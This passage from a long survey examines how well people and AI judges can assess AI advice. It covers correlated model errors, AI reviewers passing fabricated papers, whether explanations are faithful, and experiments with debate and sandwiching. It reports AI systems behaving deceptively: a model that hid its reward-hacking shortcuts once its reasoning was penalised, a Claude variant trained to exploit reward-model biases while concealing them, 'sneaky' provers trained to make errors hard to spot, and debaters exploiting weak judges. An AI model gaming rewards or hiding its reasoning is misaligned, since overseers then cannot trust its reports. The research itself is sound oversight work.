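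Models also converge on questions that have no right answer, so the truth cannot explain their agreement. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors involving time, the replies formed just two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and found only one dominant image, the river, which appeared in 80.5% of the replies. The rest used many less common images.

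They also found that time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and that the original study had used a weak comparison. It compared replies to the same prompt with replies to unrelated prompts, and by that standard almost any two answers on one topic look alike. A stricter comparison, with replies that answered the same prompt but expressed different ideas, reduced the effect without removing it. Neither study collected metaphors from people, who may use the river metaphor just as often. But a user who heard the same striking metaphor from several models would be wrong to take the repetition as a sign of insight.

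### AI judges and unsound papers

Kim's team used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This judge scored weaker models too high because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. It scored stronger models too low because it marked their correct answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. An AI judge weaker than the adviser may therefore reject the adviser's answers on questions where the adviser is right and the judge is wrong.

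Judges also favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, every judge still gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to its own, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a Llama model by Meta. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

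Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, tested whether AI reviewers would notice when a paper reported research that never took place. An agent based on GPT-5 wrote papers around invented results, and three other OpenAI models scored them. The team used 200 real submissions to a machine learning conference to set two passing scores. At the stricter score, chosen to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%, the panel accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how the agent presented them. At the looser score, it accepted between 49% and 82%. An invented paper was at least as likely to pass as an average real submission, so a pass was no evidence that anyone had done the research.

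The reviewers' comments were more informative than their scores. The model o3 raised concerns about integrity in 26% to 51% of the fabricated papers, but it gave passing scores to between a quarter and a half of the papers it had questioned. When the team told the reviewers to look for fabrication, the panel raised concerns about more papers but accepted more too. The reviewers were models from early 2025 that could not run code or look anything up, so current systems with tools may do better.

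### Objections instead of votes

Unlike a vote, a reviewer's objection can point to a particular line that a person can check. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes using models this way in mathematical research. When a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three others what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. He finds that their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation because their errors are not independent.

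Correlated errors do less damage when models are looking for flaws, because only one model has to find a flaw. Once a person has confirmed it, it doesn't matter how many other models missed it. In the test on Colombian law, the correct minority lost the vote, but a minority that points out a mistake can still win if someone can check the claim.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured how many flaws AI reviewers find. They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning, including typos, flipped signs and percentages that added up to more than 100. The best single model, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, found 61% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on clean copies. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60%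 of the astrophysics errors, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 12%.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that human experts confirmed 83% of 316 mistakes that an AI checker flagged in published papers. Errors of logic seem harder to find. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems on 115 papers, each with one error planted in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system caught only 27% of the errors, although it ran on a small model.

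These figures also limit how strongly a clean review suggests that a paper has no errors. If a reviewer misses 39% of errors, a clean review is at most about 2.6 times as likely for a paper with no errors as for a paper with one. If the reviewer misses 73%, the limit is about 1.4 times.

Idrissi can judge most objections to a proof, but a layperson can judge only some. Anyone can check that a column of figures doesn't add up, or that a cited article doesn't contain the quoted result. But if the objection is that a theorem doesn't apply in this setting, a layperson can only decide whether to believe it. A model asked to find faults can nearly always produce some, so an unconfirmed objection is weak evidence against a claim. It can still prompt someone to look again, and a second chatbot's doubts have helped end a delusion that the first one encouraged.

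### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

*Peer prediction* tries to get more out of agreement by scoring each adviser on how well its answers help to predict another adviser's. In a simple version, adviser A's score is

log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

Suppose model B labels half of all claims genuine, but 80% of those that model A labels genuine. When A labels a claim genuine, it scores log(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or 0.47 with natural logarithms, if B agrees, and −0.92 if B disagrees. Since B agrees 80% of the time, A averages about 0.19. A vague reply that would suit any claim scores zero because it doesn't change the prediction of B's label. If A answers at random and the scorer treats its answers as informative, A averages −0.22. Thoughtful answers therefore score higher on average than empty ones, and calculating the score doesn't require knowing which claims are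 genuine.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tested peer prediction on three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The only expert was a Mistral model about the size of the smallest Llama. Scores tended to be higher in subjects where the answers were more accurate, and larger models scored higher across 85 subjects. This suggests the method can rank advisers even when the expert is weak. But these results are averages over many answers, and the study partly relied on model size as a stand-in for reasoning quality.

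The method fails when models share errors, because the score rewards A for predicting B, whether or not B is right. If B has learned a mistake, A gets the maximum score for repeating it and, in the example above, −0.92 for correcting it. A real discovery made by only one model therefore gets the same score as a blunder.

Kohli tested an older method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement and then weights the votes. The method typically assumes that judges err independently once the right answer is fixed. On the main set of items, it was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote.

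One technique can prove that two models share some errors without using an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to two models separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share at least one error. Among 15 open-weight models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this test could prove that at least 11% were. The test misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those look like correct answers.

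### What makes models more independent

Choosing models from different companies helps a little. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the error correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between families. By Kish's formula, five answers are worth about 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 independent ones, respectively. Combining answers from equally strong frontier models barely improved accuracy on two hard tests. Kohli's three most correlated pairs, including Claude and Gemini, each consisted of models from different companies.

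Companies train their models on much of the same public text, which may be why brand is a weak guide to which models share errors. Models with substantially different training data should share fewer errors. Users can seldom find out what data a model was trained on, but they can look at its past mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared panels of models selected for diversity with equally capable panels. The diverse panels gave modestly fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. On graduate-level science questions, they gave 7.3 wrong answers per 100, compared with 9.3 for the other panels.

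In Kohli's tests, rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. Tools can help more, because they bring in information the models did not learn in training. In the astrophysics papers, a system that had to retrieve and read the cited articles found 47% of the planted citation errors, and no other system found more than 27%. Claude found 79% of the numerical errors by reading alone and 91% when it could run code. In machine learning, where the models seemed to have learned the literature in training, retrieving the articles gave no advantage.

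A second model that is given the first one's answer may simply follow it. Like Zhou's judge, it is more useful if it gives its own answer first, so a user can ask it the question in a new conversation, without including the first answer or hinting at which answer they prefer. A model used to find faults in an argument has to be given the argument, but the prompt can leave out who wrote it and that other models have approved it.

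## Experiments on whether an explanation matches how the answer was reached

When a doctor says that a scan led her to a diagnosis, even a patient who cannot read the scan has reason to trust the diagnosis more than a guess, because scans are fairly reliable evidence. But this holds only if the scan did lead her to it. If she had already made up her mind and then searched the scan for support, her explanation would be weak evidence that she was right, however good it sounded.

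An explanation is *faithful* if it describes the process that produced the answer. A language model can list reasons that played no part in its answer. Readers tend to favour fluent explanations and usually can't tell from the text when this has happened. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing the model's input, or by examining its internal activity, and comparing the result with its explanation.

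### Confabulation in people

People also give unfaithful explanations, usually without knowing it. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In one test, the half that controls speech saw a picture of a chicken's claw and the other half saw a snowy scene. The patient's left hand, controlled by the half that saw the snow, pointed to a picture of a shovel. When Gazzaniga asked why, the patient, whose speaking half had not seen the snow, said that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed.

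In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described similar behaviour in healthy people. Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that its position had influenced them.

Chacón Sartori (2026) argues in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* that language models do something structurally similar when they answer a request for an explanation with text that is merely probable.

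### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024. They built an approximate copy of it from 30 million *features*, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 6". They then traced how features affected one another on the way to an answer. When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two routes at once:

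1. One route estimated the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for a total near 92.
2. The other route worked out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, like an entry in a memorised table, activated a feature for a total ending in 5.
3. The two results together gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

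When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before.

They also checked that the last-digit feature affects what Claude writes. The feature is active in some texts with no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the publication year, Claude in effect adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, and gets 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

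Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because Claude learned adding and explaining separately. Training shaped its internal circuits until they produced correct sums, but it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people wrote.

### Reasoning backwards from a suggested answer

Models also write out reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can differ from how they actually reach the answer. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal ones, which included finding the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out directly, it claimed to have used a calculator it did not have. The researchers saw no sign of any calculation, although their method could have missed one.

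In another version of the cosine problem, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4, which was wrong. The last step was to multiply by 5, so Claude divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the result of the earlier step. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, Claude's reasoning changed to reach the new number. On the square root problem, Claude reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

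If a model would have written an equally convincing argument for any answer the user proposed, the argument gives someone who can't check it no evidence that the answer is true. A user can test for this without seeing inside the model by asking the question in several new conversations and suggesting a different answer in each.

### Influences that models leave out

Other experiments give models misleading hints and check whether the models mention them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight model's answer. These models first write out their "thinking", then the answer that a user normally reads.

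| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the thinking and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the thinking | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

About two-thirds of the answers didn't mention the hint, but it was missing from both the answer and the thinking in only about one case in eight, so the thinking is worth reading where a chatbot shows it. These figures probably overstate how open the models were, because the study detected mentions by searching for keywords, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it.

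*Lie to Me* (2026) also found a gap between models' thinking and their answers, and large differences between model families. In every family, models were less likely to acknowledge hints that worked through social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule. A person who mentions their opinion when asking for advice may therefore get it back with reasons that look independent and no sign that it influenced the advice.

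### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Models sometimes learn *reward hacking*, the use of shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. In a small Google training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

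During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose that the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it would have mentioned 89 and left out 11. By the end, it would have taken 126, mentioning 80 and leaving out 46. Someone who counted only the mentions would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by about a tenth, even though the model was taking 26% more of them.

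In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, although the evidence comes from small runs that Google analysed afterwards. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Penalising it might produce reasoning that looks more trustworthy but reveals less.

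Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, still scores higher than any current model on a test of this ability. The test did not exist when Google released the model, so nobody knew about the ability's strength at the time. Being able to leave something out does not show that a model is doing so, but it does mean that an omission from the reasoning is weaker evidence that the omitted factor didn't affect the answer.

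### Apparent moments of insight

Models sometimes interrupt their reasoning with a phrase such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate" and then try something else, which can look like a sudden realisation. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested whether such changes of strategy improve the answers. They trained small models on cryptic crosswords, mathematics problems and Rush Hour, a puzzle about freeing a car from a crowded grid. They then collected more than a million pieces of written reasoning and used GPT-4o to identify changes of strategy, which appeared in about 6.3% of the pieces.

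| Model and task | Answers with a change of strategy | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

Across the three tasks combined, the smallest model was right 2.6% of the time when it changed strategy and 16.4% of the time when it did not. This comparison is misleading because more than 80% of the changes occurred in Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved. In the mathematics results, which are more informative, a change of strategy was about a third as common among right answers as among wrong ones (a likelihood ratio of about 0.35).

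This is partly because models change strategy more often on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro adjusted for which problem the model was attempting, the gap in mathematics shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. In crosswords, changing strategy was associated with higher accuracy, but after the same adjustment the difference could have been due to chance.

In mathematics, "wait" was more often a sign that the model was struggling than that it had seen the answer. However, the models were small, and the method could detect only changes of approach that they put into words, so it may have missed others.

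Asking the smallest model again, with an added instruction to think again step by step, did improve its accuracy in mathematics, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected about 23% of the wrong answers but also spoiled about 23% of the right ones, so accuracy rose because the model had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that was right 90% of the time would fall to about 72%, although a stronger model would probably abandon fewer correct answers. If a chatbot changes its answer when a user asks "are you sure?", the user therefore can't assume that the second answer is better.

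### Advice that works for a different reason

An explanation of advice usually includes a claim about why the advice will work. This claim can be wrong even when the advice succeeds. In two technical tasks, Chacón Sartori used measurements to check both whether the advice worked and whether the claim was correct.

In the first task, a language model tried to make programs run faster by choosing from 12 instructions to the compiler, the software that translates a program into a form the hardware can run. The model received only indirect measurements of what the hardware was doing. In the second, it adjusted the settings used to train a neural network, and received direct measurements of how large the network's errors were and whether training was stable. At each step the model gave a reason for its choice, and Chacón Sartori checked whether the measurements changed as that reason implied.

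For the compiler, 72% of the model's choices improved the result, but only 41% of its explanations matched the measurements. For the neural network, 60% of the model's choices worked and 90% of its explanations matched. So in at least 30% of attempts at each task, the model got either the choice or the explanation right, but not both.

In one compiler test, the model said that its changes would reduce cache misses, which cause delays because the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. In one neural network test, the model correctly worked out that a new training method had made training unstable, but its fix failed, and the network's error on held-out data rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

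Chacón Sartori suggests that the model chose well for the compiler because its training data contained good rules of thumb, and explained well for the neural network because it had information about what was going wrong. The experiment doesn't establish this, since the two tasks differ in many other ways. The explanation scores are also approximate, because a measurement can move in the predicted direction by coincidence. Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty in the scores at 10 to 15 percentage points.

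A wrong explanation does the most harm when someone applies the advice elsewhere. The advice worked on the original program, but a programmer who believed the account of cache misses would wrongly conclude that the same changes help other programs with many cache misses, and would try them on programs where the changes might do nothing.

### Whether it matters how the model found the answer

Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 is false, but it is a valid proof that the answer is 95. An argument with true premises and valid steps has a true conclusion, even if its author started with a guess and worked backwards. Mathematicians often publish a proof that looks nothing like how they found it.

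In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) use the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between the "context of discovery", where people come up with hypotheses, and the "context of justification", where they test them. They argue that language models do only the first, because models produce plausible explanations from learned associations and rely on other systems for any check against reality.

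Evidence from Claude's internals suggests that the model does more than make "associations". When Claude named the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento, so the intermediate step was real. Floridi and colleagues' practical point still holds, because a model can go through real steps and reach a conclusion that nobody has tested.

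A faithful explanation can also describe bad reasoning. A model might agree with a user because the user sounded sure, and accurately give that as the reason. Even a layperson can see that this is a bad reason, so the explanation would be useful, but it would not support the answer. A faithful explanation can also describe a sensible method that starts from a false premise, and a layperson may have no way to notice that the premise is false.

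Faithfulness matters most when the reader can't check the argument or when the argument is incomplete, as most arguments in advice are. A model that recommends an investment might give five true reasons for it and leave out three reasons against it. The investor needs to know whether the model would have advised against the purchase if the facts had been worse. The investor can't learn this from reasons the model chose to fit a conclusion it had already reached.

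Someone who finds that an explanation is unfaithful should stop counting it as evidence, but this alone is no reason to think the answer is wrong. The answer's credibility then depends on the adviser's record and any other checks. For example, a programmer who refused every compiler change that came with a faulty explanation would have rejected many that worked.

### What a model's internals can add

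Looking inside a model can sometimes show whether its advice depended on relevant considerations. Lindsey's team told Claude about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and severe abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. The description did not mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features representing it were active inside the model. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gall bladder. Its original suggestion had depended on a diagnosis it had not yet named.

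Examining a model's internals can also reveal a bias that its answers don't disclose. Researchers trained a version of Claude to exploit known biases in the programs that score answers during training, and penalised it for mentioning them. After listing some top law schools, for example, it often reminded the user to vote, or to call the emergency services if they witnessed a crime. In samples of 50 replies, suppressing the internal features related to these biases cut the emergency reminders from 42% to 6% and the voting reminders from 56% to zero.

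In these cases, the researchers had a good idea of what to look for. Their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts captured only a small part of what the model did. They also couldn't use it to explain why Claude paid attention to the user's suggested answer in the cosine problem. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the work takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of a few dozen words, and most advice that needs checking is much longer. People outside the company that runs a closed model can't do this work because they have no access to the model's internals.

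A cruder internal signal, the model's own probabilities, may be more useful for now. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers of the explanations could. But internal signals can also mislead. Claude has features that indicate it recognises a name and suppress its default response of saying it doesn't know. When researchers activated these features for the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, Claude claimed that he played chess. The same thing can happen without intervention when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person.

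Even a complete reading of a model's internals would show only how it reached its answer, not whether the answer was correct. A model that had learned a false medical belief from its training data could follow the same orderly steps from symptoms to diagnosis as one that had learned a true belief. Researchers would have to check what happened to the patients to tell which model had learned the true belief.

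## Experiments with debate and with judges who know less than the adviser

To find out whether a procedure helps people judge advice they can't check, researchers test it on questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. An AI system or a person advises the judge, and the researchers count how often the judge ends up right. They call this design *sandwiching*, because the adviser's ability lies between that of the judge and that of the experts who supplied the answers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version, in which people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model did alone, and better than they did without it.

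Most later experiments compare debate with consultancy. In a *debate*, two advisers argue for different answers and the judge picks one. In a *consultancy*, the judge hears one adviser, who argues for the right answer half of the time and for a wrong one the other half. Real advisers are usually right more often than that, so consultancy is a weak baseline. A harder test is whether the judge does better with debate than with no help at all.

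### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had 19 people, most with experience in competitive debating, argue and judge questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, although the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

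The judges' mistakes help explain the difference. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply it. When debates ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had often overlooked good evidence (46% of cases), or the judge had stopped after one round (25%), before either side could answer the other.

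When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage over consultancy, in which it argued alone for one answer. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers, and judges in consultancies did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters by generating 16 drafts of each argument and using the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. Greater persuasive skill made the AI judges more accurate when two equally skilled debaters argued opposite sides, but less accurate when a consultant argued unopposed.

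These debates also relied on a tool that checked quotations against the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story that supported the wrong answer. Few difficult questions come with a text that can settle them in this way.

### Hidden text and argument

A debater can help a judge by quoting evidence the judge hasn't seen or by helping the judge weigh an argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* by using nine sets of questions. In three sets, only the debaters could see an article containing the answer. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, science and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

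When the questions were about a hidden article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but judges who could read the article did even better. When there was no hidden article, most of debate's advantage over unaided answering disappeared. On the text-only questions of this second kind, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro had no clear gain, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself. Much of the benefit in the earlier experiments therefore probably came from debaters passing on text the judges could not see.

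Kenton and colleagues also tested cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to ordinary advice. A judge who heard only this adviser was about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second model had to argue against it, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when argument alone helps a judge. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model gave the verdict. The judge's score, out of 100, gave equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points for three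 of the five pairings of strong and weak models and made no difference for the other two.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections by working through them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic was present. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge had worked something out for itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, that fell to 16% to 31%, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

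Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones involved the most capable models, so general ability may explain part of the difference. But it makes sense that an objection mainly helps a judge who can check it, for example by running an input that makes a program fail. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable.

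### Contested claims and current models

People usually have some opinion before they ask for advice. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o that could cite reference articles. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Both groups gained about seven points from debate.

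In the consultancies, a judge's being persuaded by a single adviser was only weak evidence that the adviser was right. When the consultant argued against the judge's first opinion, the judge changed sides in 75% of sessions if the consultant was right and 51% if the consultant was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 people and a more recent debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered ten little-known subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). By design, about half of the judges started with a false general belief about the subject. The table compares human judges' accuracy in the four studies. The starting figures for the two sets of stories come from judges who had seen no arguments.

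| Questions and debaters | Material supplied only to the advisers | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction stories, human debaters (2023) | Whole story | about 50% → 74% | about 50% → 84% |
| Science-fiction stories, AI debaters (2024) | Whole story | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| COVID-19 claims, AI debaters (2025) | Reference articles | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
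| Little-known science and technology, AI debaters (2026) | None | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

The gain in the last row is statistically significant, but the debate group began below 50%, so judges who stopped trusting their first guess and then chose at random would also have improved. The final 58% comes from only about 90 people and is not clearly better than guessing. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, a verdict with 84% accuracy would have a likelihood ratio of about 5, and one with 58% accuracy about 1.4.

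More confident judges were right more often. In the same study, judges who were at least 75% sure after reading a debate were right 74% of the time. When the researchers combined several judges' votes and gave more weight to confident judges, the group verdict was right 65% of the time.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges that were not told what to believe. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger models probably knew most of the facts already, so debate had little to correct.

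### Rhetoric inside a debate

An opponent can expose a false claim, but the judge may still be persuaded by how well it is presented. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people one debate each about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, they had rewritten one side's speeches to make them longer, add jargon, include logical fallacies or exploit the influence of what readers had seen first, without changing the facts of the story.

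On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The true effect could plausibly be from 3 to 14 points, and the study was too small to show which techniques worked. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

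Only 30% of readers correctly identified which side was using such techniques, and those who did were less likely than others to choose that side. Readers who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited other things, such as motive. This doesn't prove that telling readers to look for physical evidence would help, since better judges may do so anyway. Readers were also right more often when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63% against 41%). But each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories could explain some of that gap.

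### Training explanations to be checkable

A developer can also train the adviser to write answers that are easier to check, without adding an opposing debater. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with three roles in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A "helpful" model learned to write correct solutions that a small verifier would accept. A "sneaky" model learned to write incorrect solutions that would fool it. The verifier learned to tell the correct solutions from the incorrect ones, and the cycle repeated.

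During training, the helpful model became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure also judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately as training went on, even though the training had relied on small AI verifiers. A developer may therefore be able to make answers easier for humans to check without paying humans to check each one.

But people became worse at judging the sneaky model's solutions. The process that taught the other model to be clear also trained this one to make its mistakes hard to see. A reader would therefore need to know which kind of training an adviser had received before taking clarity as a good sign.

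Training for checkability can also reduce accuracy. The helpful model gets no reward for a correct solution that the verifier fails to recognise, so training favours methods that a weak model can follow over better methods that it can't. If an adviser's most valuable insights are the hardest for people to follow, this could remove some of them.

Later work has used debate as a training method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training models on the verdicts of an AI judge that read an answer alone, an answer and a critique, or an answer, a critique and a reply. When the judge was deliberately weakened, each extra turn helped keep its verdicts accurate. A model trained with the weakened judge and all three turns was almost as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and two turns.

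The reply did not help with the normal judge, much as rebuttals did not help in the tests by Elasky and colleagues. Training against a judge also remains risky. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### The transfer argument

All of these experiments need an answer key. Nobody has one for most of philosophy and ethics, for long-range strategy, or for a policy whose effects will take decades to appear. The usual case for relying on AI advice about such questions is an argument from transfer:

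1. An adviser and a procedure for judging it give reliable results on questions with known answers.
2. Questions without known answers are similar in the ways that matter to the procedure.
3. The results are therefore probably reliable on those questions too.

People reason this way about human experts, often sensibly. A structural engineer whose bridges have stood for thirty years is worth listening to about an untried design. The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which researchers can partly test by treating one field as if its answers could not be checked and predicting the results there from another field.

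The debate experiments amount to such a test, and the results are discouraging. Debate helped judges answer questions about stories hidden from them, but Kenton and colleagues found that it gave little or no advantage over answering unaided in mathematics and logic. Disputes in ethics are more like the mathematics and logic questions, since there is usually no hidden text for a debater to quote. Elasky and colleagues hope that their more positive result will carry over to research planning and experimental design, but they have not tested this.

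The experiments are also easier to judge than real disputes. In most of them, one of the two answers is right, so a judge who rules out one can accept the other. Two advisers who disagree about the moral status of animals, for example, could both be wrong, and the judge could correctly decide that one had argued better without getting closer to the truth.

Even if debate does well in experiments, its verdicts are weaker evidence in a field where it might not work. Suppose that a verdict is right five times in six where the procedure works, a likelihood ratio of 5, and half the time where it doesn't. Someone who gives the procedure a 50% chance of working for philosophy should expect a verdict there to be right two-thirds of the time, a likelihood ratio of 2. A favorable verdict would then raise a claim's chance of being true from 10% to 18%, compared with 36% if the procedure were known to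 work. Ten debates with the same verdict would not establish that the claim is true, because judges might consistently prefer whichever answer is easier to argue for.

### Whether uncheckable questions differ in kind

In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. They can test some of it by experiment or by formal methods such as proof. He calls the rest "conceptual", regardless of the skills needed to produce it. Einstein's work on relativity relied heavily on abstract thought, but it was not conceptual in this sense because observations could test it.

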